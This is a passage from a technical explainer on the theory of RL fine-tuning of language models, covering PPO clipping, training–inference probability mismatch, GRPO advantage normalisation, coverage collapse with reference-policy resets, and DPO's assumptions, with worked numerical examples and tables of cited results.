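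Every ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step, so clipping has no effect on that step, however large it is. In the three-story example, the average updates were −0.30 for A and +0.15 for B and C. With a learning rate of 5, one step multiplies the probabilities of B and C by about 2.2 and that of A by 0.23. All three ratios are then far outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, and their gradients are zero. Clipping stops the probabilities from moving further but doesn't move them back. Yao and colleagues cite this lack of a corrective gradient as a reason to replace the clip with a smooth penalty.

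The old policy in the ratio differs from the reference policy in the KL penalty. The old policy changes with every batch, so clipping limits how far the policy can move in each batch, but not how far it can move in total. A response can become 1.2 times as likely in each batch, and about 38 times as likely after 20 batches.

### Ratios and rare tokens

The improvement bound limits how much probability moves in total, while clipping limits the relative change in each sampled token's probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, these two quantities can differ greatly. Yao and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability drops from 99% to 80%. Its ratio is 0.81, so PPO doesn't clip it, although 19% of the probability at that position has moved. A token that rises from 0.001% to 0.1% has a ratio of 100, but its probability has changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

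Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BandPO* that fixed clip ranges suppress rare but good choices and make entropy collapse faster. With a clip range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 8% can gain only 1.6 percentage points before clipping removes its gradient, however good the response was. Letting it gain 40 points would require a clip range of about 5, which would place no limit on a token that starts at 80%. If no step overshoots, a token that starts at 0.001% needs 60 batches to reach 50%. They propose widening the clip range for rare tokens, which gave better results on mathematics benchmarks with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

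### Details that matter more than the algorithm

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues measured how much clipping helps on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with a clip range of 0.2, between 0.62 and 0.74 with various KL penalties, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. For some years, researchers credited clipping with PPO's advantage over TRPO.

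Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found another explanation in the code. OpenAI's standard PPO implementation contained nine additions that the original paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaled rewards, a special initialisation of the network, a falling learning rate and a cap on the size of the gradient. They trained agents with all 16 combinations of four of these additions, choosing the best learning rate for each. Reward scaling, initialisation and the falling learning rate were all necessary for the highest scores. When they added similar features to TRPO and removed them from PPO, they found that these features affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did.

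The additions also changed how far the policy moved. In runs on a simulated humanoid, the largest probability ratio regularly exceeded the limit that clipping is supposed to enforce. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. It kept rising without the additions, but with them it peaked halfway through training and then fell. A proof about the clipped objective alone would therefore leave out part of what kept the updates small.

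Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested the other parts of the theory in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. They found that the estimated gradients correlated poorly with the true gradient, the value networks failed to fit the true value function, and the surrogate objective did not match the actual rewards.

These experiments used small networks, and some of the nine additions, such as normalised observations, do not apply to text. But training language models can be just as sensitive to details. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a small model with PPO on text from an out-of-date copy of the policy, and its accuracy fell to zero. Marek and Ryabinin had reported that year that PPO still works on out-of-date text. Li, Zhou and Lan trace the difference to the denominator of the ratio. They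 used the policy just before the current batch, so each ratio started at 1 even when the text came from a much older model, and clipping did not account for the accumulated change.

### A guarantee for clipping, critic and reuse together

Earlier proofs usually covered one part of PPO at a time. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses clipping, a learned value network (the critic) and repeated passes over a batch in a single theorem. These parts are difficult to analyse together because errors in the critic distort the policy update, and each policy update changes the values that the critic is trained to predict.

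The theorem bounds the average squared length of the true gradient during training, and also the average error in the critic's parameters. It assumes that:

- the critic can represent the true values, and its loss is convex near the best parameters
- the estimated advantages are bounded, and the update uses them without rescaling
- the KL divergence from the old policy, averaged over states, stays below a budget $\kappa$ at every gradient step
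- every relevant token always has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$
- the critic learns fast enough relative to the policy.

The last condition requires a coupling coefficient below 1. This coefficient is proportional to the square of the ratio of the policy's learning rate to the critic's, so halving the policy's learning rate reduces the coefficient to a quarter. At λ = 1, the coefficient is zero, so the condition always holds.

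With suitable settings, both averages shrink like $T^{-2/5}$ after $T$ updates, so making them ten times smaller takes about 316 times as many updates. The batches also have to grow, which raises the total number of responses about 3,200-fold, and the KL budget has to shrink.

If the batch size and the KL budget stay fixed, the bound never falls below a floor. Let $G$ be the largest possible length of the gradient of a token's log-probability, $H$ the length of a response, $S$ the number of possible trajectories and $B$ the number of responses in a batch. The floor is at least $4F$, where

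$$\frac{F}{G^2A_{\max}^2} = \frac{16}{p_{\min}^2}\min\Big\{1,\frac{S}{4B}\Big\} + 8\kappa\big(1+\sqrt H\big)^2 + 8\kappa\Big(1+\frac1c\Big)^2$$

The first term comes from reusing a finite batch, the second from the policy drifting away from the one that generated the text, and the third from clipping. If $A_{\max}$ also bounds the true advantages, the squared gradient is at most $G^2A_{\max}^2$, so the theorem is informative only if $4F < G^2A_{\max}^2$.

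For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $p_{\min}$ is at most $10^{-5}$, since the probabilities sum to 1. There are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the minimum in the first term is 1 for any real batch. The first term then makes the floor at least $6.4 \times 10^{11}$ times the largest possible squared gradient. In a trained model the rarest tokens have probabilities far below $10^{-5}$, so the floor is even higher.

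Su and colleagues allow any smaller proven limit on the probability ratios to replace $1/p_{\min}$. But even a limit of 1.2 would leave the floor at 92 times the largest possible squared gradient, and an informative bound would need batches about 23 times as large as the number of possible answers.

The other two terms are less extreme. With a clip range of 0.2, they allow an informative bound if $\kappa$ is below about 0.0002 for 100-token responses, or about 0.000003 for 10,000-token responses. In an example from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, the first PPO update on a robot task produced a KL divergence of about 0.02. A narrower clip range makes the third term larger, because more of the gradient is lost.

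Su and colleagues also prove a version for tabular critics, in which the required data depend on the number of states and actions instead of the number of complete trajectories. This greatly reduces the data needed when many trajectories pass through the same few states. In their worked example, 100 steps allow about $10^{30}$ different paths, but the critic needs only 199 parameters, and the required data grow polynomially with the number of steps. Text lacks this structure if the state is everything written so far, because the number of states can then grow exponentially too, as Su and colleagues note. For 100-token answers, the tabular version needs batches of about $10^{1500}$ responses, far more than the original theorem requires. The factor of $1/p_{\min}^2$ also remains. A compact state like the ones Yuan and Xie use for puzzles would help much more than a better proof that still uses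 the full history as the state.

The theorem leaves out several features of deployed training. PPO implementations often rescale the advantages in each batch, and GRPO does so within each group, which changes the average update in a way the proof doesn't cover. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees don't extend to unrestricted neural networks, where convexity near the best critic is a strong assumption. Their experiments use problems with two and eight steps. In the eight-step problem, clipping had no effect with 16 updates per batch, but with 64 updates it lowered the final reward by 0.3 to 0.6%.

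A small gradient also doesn't imply a good policy. Suppose a model writes the worst of three stories 99.98% of the time and each of the other two 0.01% of the time. The squared gradient with respect to the three stories' parameters is only about $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Su and colleagues cite work that proves global optimality for other variants of PPO, including one that fits a neural policy to the result of a different update rule.

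### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

Su and colleagues, like most theorists, assume that the old policy generated the text and that the algorithm has access to that policy's token probabilities. In deployed systems, a fast inference engine such as vLLM generates the text and separate training software computes the gradients. The two compute different probabilities for the same token even with identical parameters.

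One cause is rounding. BF16, a common number format, keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. Two engines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different results.

The differences are worse in mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4, where a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of parameters, called experts. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a small rounding difference can send a token to another expert, which changes the computation in all later layers. In their measurements, rounding accounted for the many small differences, and routing greatly amplified the rare large ones. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via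 a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference in token probability is small, but that the largest in a batch can reach 1.0, meaning one engine treats a token as certain and the other as impossible.

Lower precision adds to the rounding error. Developers often generate text with parameters stored in eight or even four bits, because generation takes up much of the cost of training. Asynchronous training adds a second source of mismatch, since the engine keeps writing with old parameters while the trainer updates its own. Li, Zhou and Lan separate the two by computing one more probability, the one that the training software gives with the engine's old parameters:

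$$\log\frac{p_{\theta}}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\theta}}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

Here $q$ is the engine's probability for the token and $p_\theta$ is the trainer's current probability. In their experiments, the numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant during training, while the lag grew with every update until the engine received new parameters.

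Even a small mismatch between the engine and the trainer can make training unstable. If the policy being trained generates the text itself, giving every token the same advantage has no effect on average because the updates for different tokens cancel, but with a mismatch they don't. Suppose the engine samples "frog" 60% of the time and "toad" 40%, the trainer gives each 50%, and both have an advantage of −1. "Frog" is sampled more often, so the trainer lowers its probability below 50%, moving it further from the engine's 60%. With an advantage of +1, the trainer would raise the probability, moving it closer to the engine's.

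Li, Zhou and Lan measured the damage from mismatch on a number puzzle, training a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 40 steps. The model solved 8.2% of test problems before training and 46.5% after training without extra mismatch. The conditions with extra mismatch included one in which the engine used eight-bit numbers (FP8) and one in which it kept its initial parameters for all 40 steps.

| Method | Eight-bit engine | Out-of-date engine | Both |
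|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| PPO | 26.2% | 0.0% | – |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Importance sampling and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

Importance sampling multiplies each token's update by the ratio $p_\theta/q$, capped at 2 in these runs. Score centering subtracts the average push that the engine's own distribution would produce, which restores the cancellation in the frog and toad example. Centering eliminated the effect of low precision. With old parameters, even the best method scored more than 14 points below training on fresh text, though keeping the same parameters for a whole run is an extreme case. The test set had only 64 problems, so differences of one or two points mean little.

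### Corrections and their limits

Exact importance sampling solves the problem for each token in theory, but a few very large importance weights can dominate the update. For a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact weights made their error bound more than twenty times as large as it was without weights. Developers therefore cap the weights or drop tokens with extreme ones, accepting some bias to reduce noise.

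Yu and colleagues show that a fixed cap mostly affects uncertain tokens. If a disagreement between the engines triples a token's odds, a token with a probability of 10% under the trainer gets a weight of 2.8, while one with a probability of 99% gets 1.02. They propose a cap that tightens as the token becomes more certain. This cap gave the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested. The code again needed a safeguard, in this case a minimum width for the cap. Without it, the cap for nearly certain tokens became so tight that it reacted to rounding in the stored probabilities, and the average score fell from 34.8 to 29.0.

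Weights on single tokens also leave a gap in the theory, because they correct the choice of the next token but not the probability of having reached that point in the text. Correcting a whole response requires multiplying the ratios of all its tokens. If each ratio is off by a random 1% or so, the product over 10,000 tokens is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. *QaRL* (2026) keeps the weight for the engine mismatch separate from PPO's own ratio, so that clipping responds only to changes that training caused.

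Some developers instead try to remove the mismatch at its source, either by training in FP16, which has three more significant binary digits than BF16, or by making the trainer reuse the engine's choice of experts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that makes training and generation agree bit for bit. DeepSeek generates text with four-bit expert parameters, and the trainer rounds its own copy in the same way before using it. These measures address the numerical discrepancy but not policy lag. Su and colleagues extend their theorem to delayed updates, with extra error terms and a tighter limit on the critic's learning rate. Li, Zhou and Lan instead send new parameters to the engine once the importance weights are so uneven that the effective sample size falls below half the actual size.

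Restarting interrupted responses would favour short answers, as described earlier. None of these importance weights can correct that bias, because both engines would still assign every token the same probability and all the weights would equal 1. DeepSeek avoids the bias by saving every token. According to DeepSeek, restarting with the same random seed would also avoid it if generation were fully deterministic, but the engine would have to regenerate the lost text.

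## GRPO and related methods: what is proved when training starts from a pretrained model

GRPO drops PPO's value network, one of the hardest parts of PPO to analyse. The resulting algorithm is close to a plain policy gradient, so theorists can ask how fast such an algorithm improves a model that already writes good responses occasionally. According to Huang and colleagues, most earlier guarantees either assumed that training starts from a uniform policy or didn't rule out poor results from a good starting model.

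### One group of eight responses

GRPO samples $G$ responses to each prompt and gives every token of response $i$ the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

It then maximises the average, over the $G$ responses, of

$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-c,1+c)A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big]$$

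where $t$ runs over the $|y_i|$ tokens of response $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio that PPO also clips. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, whereas InstructGPT's version of PPO subtracts it from the reward. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models turn the penalty off.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a verifier gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. If one answer is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33 = 2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38. The table also includes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a 2025 variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

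| Correct answers | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Dr. GRPO, correct | Dr. GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lambert shows that Dr. GRPO's advantages match those of an older method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, up to a constant factor, which is 8/7 for groups of eight responses. REINFORCE leave-one-out compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

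### What the two divisions change

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what GRPO maximises. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the average update would be proportional to $\nabla p$ and would simply raise the pass rate. In a large group the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

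If we ignore clipping, the penalty and the division by length, GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts instead of the average pass rate $p$. Raising the pass rate on one prompt from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51% on another.

The effect is weaker in small groups. With very large groups, a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts has five times the weight of one that it solves half the time. With groups of eight, it has only 1.4 times the weight, because 92% of the groups for the harder problem contain no correct answer and a lone success gets an advantage of at most 2.65. GRPO's objective therefore depends on the group size. It is debatable whether the extra weight is a fault. Lambert calls it a bias but adds that removing it gives less influence to hard problems where only a few answers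 succeed, which may be the most useful ones.

The division by length comes from common implementation practice, not from a formal derivation of the loss. Samineni and colleagues showed that it spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly over its tokens. Its effect on the whole objective also has a simple form. For rewards of 0 or 1, and without the standard deviation, the average update is proportional to

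$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\Big]\nabla p \;+\; \nabla\,\mathrm{Cov}\Big(r,\frac{1}{|y|}\Big)$$

The first term raises the pass rate as usual. The second makes correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer, even if the pass rate stays the same. If all answers have the same length throughout training, the second term is zero.

### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues start with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method from which PPO and GRPO descend. They assume exact gradients, which rules out noise as a cause of failure, and a separate parameter for every response. Even then, training can make the best response much less likely than it was under the starting model while the expected reward rises. They call this coverage collapse.

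One example has a single prompt and 102 possible responses. The best response has a reward of 1, and the model writes it 1/16 of the time. The second best has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 1/3. The other 100 each have a reward of 0 and share the remaining probability equally.

The average reward starts at 0.33. The first update to each response's parameter is proportional to its probability times the difference between its reward and that average, which gives +0.042 for the best response, +0.157 for the runner-up and −0.002 for each of the others. The runner-up's parameter rises almost four times as fast as the best response's, only because the model already writes the runner-up more often. The worthless responses' parameters barely change, so those responses lose probability mainly because the runner-up's parameter rises, which also takes probability from the best response.

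Once the model gives the second-best response nearly every time, the average reward stays just above 0.8. The update for the best response is its probability times about 0.2. If that probability has fallen to 0.1%, the update is 0.0002, and recovery takes thousands of steps.

A KL penalty towards the starting model pulls the best response's probability back up, but only weakly. In the theorem's construction, β can be at most about 2.2ε if the penalised optimum is to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. The pull also grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. At β = 0.02, when the ratio of the best response's probability to the runner-up's falls a hundredfold, the penalty has the same effect as adding 0.09 to the difference in their rewards. The gradient then multiplies this by the best response's tiny probability.

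The theorem uses a similar example in which the starting model writes the best response 1/6 of the time, so its coverage is 6. The runner-up has a reward of $1-3\varepsilon$ and a probability of 1/3, and about $1/\varepsilon$ worthless responses share the rest. For any learning rate $\alpha$ up to 1/5 and any penalty towards the starting model, the number of steps before REINFORCE stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward is at least

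$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

Without a penalty, the lower bound is $\frac{2}{315\alpha}e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$. The table evaluates both at $\alpha = 1/5$.

| Tolerance ε | Minimum steps with a KL penalty | Minimum steps without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 680 | $4\times10^{25}$ |
| 0.0001 | $6\times10^{10}$ | $10^{270}$ |

Earlier lower bounds grew with the coverage of the starting model, so they were small when that coverage was good. This one is exponential even at a coverage of 6. But the bound is large only when the tolerance is far below 1%, and the policy loses only about $3\varepsilon$ during the plateau, because the second-best response is nearly as good as the best. For a developer, the example with a gap of 0.2 is more worrying than the theorem's construction.

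On a single prompt, collapse of this kind also requires a reward with at least three levels. If a verifier gives only 0 or 1, the expected reward on a prompt equals the probability of an optimal response, so one can't rise while the other falls. Exact gradient ascent on a single prompt, with small enough steps, therefore never makes coverage worse than in the starting model. Across several prompts that share parameters, average reward could still rise while coverage worsens on some of them. Reward models, judges and partial credit give graded rewards, so collapse is possible with them even on one prompt.

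### Resetting the reference policy

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to penalise departure from the latest policy instead of the starting model. The penalty can then be strong, because the policy needs to improve only a little before the reference catches up with it. They call the general scheme Approximate Policy Mirror Descent. Their version of PPO without clipping, PPO-NoClip, works as follows:

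1. The current policy becomes the reference and writes one response to each of $N$ prompts.
2. The algorithm takes $K$ gradient steps on expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from that reference. It reuses the same batch throughout and multiplies each response's contribution by its probability ratio.
3. The result becomes the current policy, and the process starts again.

As with Llama 3's rounds, $T$ rounds at $\beta$ would give the same policy as one round at $\beta/T$ if every round reached its exact optimum. Reward and coverage would both improve in every round, and the remaining loss would be at most $(\beta\log C)/T$, where $C$ is the starting model's coverage.

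Real rounds stop short of the optimum, and the errors accumulate. The central theorem allows for this. If every round ends within a KL divergence of

$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

from its optimum, the final loss is at most $\beta\log(2C)/T$. In addition, on most prompts, every policy along the way writes an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model did.

Suppose the coverage is 10, β = 1 and the tolerance is 0.1. Thirty rounds are then enough, but each must end within a KL divergence of about $4\times10^{-7}$ from its optimum. Here "most prompts" means at least 76% of them, and raising that guaranteed share to 95% would take about $10^{43}$ rounds.

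For policies that are linear in fixed features, with rewards linear in the same features, PPO-NoClip meets the condition with

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{CB^3}{\varepsilon^3}\right)\ \text{gradient steps} \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde O\!\left(\frac{CB^3\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^3}\right)\ \text{responses}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector. It is never smaller than the largest reward, and the algorithm sets β equal to it. The strong penalty keeps the policy close both to its reference and to the optimum of the round, so the gradient never vanishes far from that optimum.

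With 4,096 features, a coverage of 10, $B = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 steps and 41 million responses. A large developer could run training of that size. But the formulas leave out constants, and including only the factor of 64 and the logarithms from the accuracy condition raises the figures to about 76 million steps and $3\times10^{11}$ responses. The proof also allows a response's probability to grow by a factor of up to $e^8$, about 3,000, within a round, which probably adds more large constants. The bound is still much closer to real training than the earlier ones for PPO, because it doesn't depend on the number of possible responses or the probability of the rarest token.

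The $1/\varepsilon^3$ rate is polynomial and the lower bound for REINFORCE is exponential, but even without constants, the rate falls below the bound only at tolerances under about 0.00008 with a KL penalty, or about 0.003 without one. At larger tolerances the theorems don't establish which method is faster, so the evidence there comes from simulation. Huang and colleagues ran both methods on the example with 102 responses, using exact gradients and the same learning rate.

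| Method | β | Steps to reach a reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, fixed reference | 0.04 | 7,364 |
| PPO-NoClip, reset every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 |
| PPO-NoClip, reset every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 |

The paper concludes from its theory that developers should solve each round fairly well before moving on, whereas the usual practice is to take one to four gradient steps per batch. In its simulation, though, ten steps per round worked much better than a hundred, so the strict accuracy condition may be needed more for the proof than for training.

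A single prompt that the starting model can never solve makes these bounds infinite. A more general version of the theorem avoids this by comparing the trained policy with any chosen policy instead of the best possible one. The bound then depends on how well the starting model covers that policy.

### Clipping as a way to save samples

PPO introduced clipping as an alternative to a KL penalty. PPO-Lite, the clipped version that Huang and colleagues analyse, uses both. The penalty determines the policy each round moves toward, and clipping limits the influence of responses with very large probability ratios, as the caps on importance weights do. The batch size can therefore depend on the clip range instead of the largest ratio that occurs.

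This result doesn't require linear policies. It requires a finite class of policies that contains the exact optimum of every round, and it needs

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{C R^3\,(\log|\Pi|+\log(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^3}\right)$$

responses, where $R$ is the largest absolute reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. For a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, a coverage of 10, $R = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about $9\times10^{14}$ responses.

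The theorem does not bound the number of gradient steps. It assumes that some optimiser nearly maximises the clipped objective in each round, which is hard to guarantee because that objective has kinks at the clip limits. There is a step bound for linear policies, but only because the strong penalty keeps all ratios inside the clip range. Clipping then never takes effect, and the result reduces to the one for PPO-NoClip. It is an open problem whether clipping can preserve coverage without a penalty.

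The theorem sets the clip limits at $e^{-2R/\beta}$ and $e^{2R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the largest reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. When $\beta = R$, the range is 0.14 to 7.4. An upper limit of 1.2, as in PPO, would require a $\beta$ of about $11R$. Developers use far weaker penalties. With $\beta = 0.005$ and $R = 1$, for example, the upper limit is $e^{400}$, which is effectively no clipping.

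### The squared-loss objectives behind Kimi

Moonshot trained Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 with another kind of objective. It comes from rearranging the formula for the optimal policy of a round:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} = r(x,y) - b^*(x), \qquad b^*(x) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

One can therefore look for the optimum by regression, choosing the policy whose scaled log-ratios are closest to the rewards minus a baseline. Moonshot's loss is the average of

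$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - r(x,y) + b(x)\Big)^2$$

over responses from the current policy $\pi_t$. It has no explicit penalty, but the logarithm keeps the new policy near the old one. Both Kimi models use the latest policy in the denominator, so they reset the reference.

Kimi K2 uses the mean reward as the baseline $b$, which is lower than the exact value $b^*$. In the example with three frog stories and β = 1, the mean is 0.5 and $b^*$ is 0.77. No policy can match the targets computed from the mean, because their probabilities add up to 131%. The policy that fits them best writes stories A, B and C 33%, 39% and 28% of the time, compared with 28%, 38% and 34% at the true optimum. Expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.95 instead of 1.06, so the biased baseline leads to a smaller update in this round.

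A stronger penalty shrinks this bias but requires more rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that the method still reaches any tolerance, though somewhat less efficiently than PPO-NoClip. Its loss is convex for linear policies, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Estimating $b^*$ from more responses per prompt takes fewer gradient steps but more responses in total. Huang and colleagues also cite mathematics experiments by Xu and colleagues in which training was more stable with the mean.

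Rebel, a related method, removes the baseline by fitting the difference between two responses to the same prompt. The table uses the same values as before and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Gradient steps | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | 10,000 | 41 million |
| Kimi-style, mean baseline | 56,000 | 230 million |
| Rebel with both responses from the current policy | 10,000 | 10,000 |

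Rebel's advantage probably depends on assuming that the reward is exactly linear in the policy's features. Under that assumption, the round's optimum fits every sampled pair perfectly, so there is no noise to average out. A real language model would fit the pairs with some error, and the advantage could be much smaller.

### What "stylized" means here

Huang and colleagues describe their versions of PPO and GRPO as stylized. The table compares them with common practice.

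| | Analysed algorithms | Deployed training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, in the step bounds | Linear scores over frozen features | All layers of a transformer usually change |
| Reward | Known exactly and linear in the same features | Verifier, judge or reward model |
| Weight on a response | Raw reward, in the PPO versions | Advantage |
| Probability ratio | One for the whole response | Usually one per token |
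| Reference policy | Reset after every batch | Fixed, reset occasionally, or absent |
| Gradient steps per batch | Enough to nearly solve the round | Usually one to four |

For long responses, it matters a lot whether the ratio is computed per token or per response. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, no token comes near PPO's clip limit of 1.2, but the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely, which exceeds the $e^8$ that the proof for PPO-NoClip allows in one round. Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a GRPO variant with one ratio per response, takes the geometric mean over tokens, which would be 1.01 here, so it doesn't use the theorem's ratio either.

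The analysis also leaves out both of GRPO's divisions. Dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by that standard deviation. On a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the penalty is effectively ten times weaker. The theorem relies on a strong penalty on every prompt, but GRPO weakens it most on prompts where the best response is already rare.

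All the results concern single responses to a prompt. They do not cover agents that take many steps, which Huang and colleagues list as future work.

### Evidence from training runs

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that an algorithm can do without clipping. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed the ratios and clipping from GRPO but kept its advantages and a KL penalty with β = 0.005. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion on 1,800 school mathematics problems, using groups of eight responses. To save memory, they updated only added parameters, about 10% of the original number.

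Across nine benchmarks and three models, the simplified version scored higher than GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons, lower in nine, and the same in one. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time. The advantage came entirely from the Qwen models, where the simplified version won 13 of 18 comparisons. On Llama, each method won four. The results are therefore better evidence that dropping clipping did no harm in these runs than that it helped.

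The experiments by Carrino and colleagues may not test clipping at all. They report neither the clip range nor the number of updates per batch, and with a single update per batch, clipping would never have taken effect. In the original PPO paper, removing clipping without adding a penalty badly hurt performance in the robot experiments, but those experiments used several passes over each batch.

The same study gives a reason for caution about the theory's use of raw rewards. When Carrino and colleagues removed both clipping and group advantages and trained on raw rewards, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.9% on the English mathematics benchmarks, down from 32.8% before training. With group advantages but no clipping, it reached 38.3%. Group advantages subtract the group's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation, so the experiment removed both steps at once. Either step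 could account for the difference, since subtracting the mean reduces noise without changing the direction of the exact gradient, while dividing changes the objective. The theorem relies on enormous batches to control noise, but the experiments used a batch size of 24.

Developers were already resetting reference policies before this theory appeared. Huang and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement learning runs. Its developers found that a penalty towards a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow learning, so they reset the reference periodically. DeepSeek-R1's training also used periodic resets, and the developers of an earlier DeepSeek model, DeepSeekMath, replaced the reference whenever they retrained the reward model. Other successful recipes, such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, have no KL penalty and so no reference to reset.

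ProRL's results are consistent with the theoretical claim that a strong penalty towards a fixed reference limits improvement. They are weaker evidence that resets prevent coverage collapse. ProRL's developers reset the reference because the policy was moving too slowly, whereas in a collapse the policy moves freely in the wrong direction. To detect a collapse, a developer would have to track how often the model writes its best responses to each prompt, because average reward keeps rising while those responses disappear.

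## DPO: when it matches reward-based training and when it does not

DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons with a supervised loss, so unlike PPO and GRPO, it does not need a reward or newly generated text throughout training. It has largely disappeared from the leading recipes. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the objective that InstructGPT's training maximises, and several papers then described DPO and reward-based training as equivalent. The derivation is short, but it rests on four assumptions.

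### From the optimal policy to the loss

Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimal policy and multiplying by β gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences between rewards. DPO then puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a person preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss is

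$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\Big)$$

In the example with three frog stories and β = 1, the logarithms of the optimal policy's ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus 0.77. A policy therefore implies a reward for every response, and DPO fits that implied reward to the comparisons.

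The result matches reward-based training if:

- people choose between responses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts
- the class of policies contains $\pi^*$
- training reaches the minimum of the loss, with enough comparisons to reveal the true choice probabilities
- the comparisons cover the responses that the trained policy might write.

When users disagree, the first assumption fails for both methods, and Gölz and colleagues found the same distortion for DPO as for RLHF.

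The third assumption fails if each pair has only one recorded choice. The winner has then won 100% of its comparisons, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implied rewards grows. If a response lost every comparison, exact minimisation with a separate parameter for every response would push its probability to zero, however large β is. Identity preference optimization (IPO), described in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), avoids this by training the gap towards a fixed value.

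### Limited reward and policy classes

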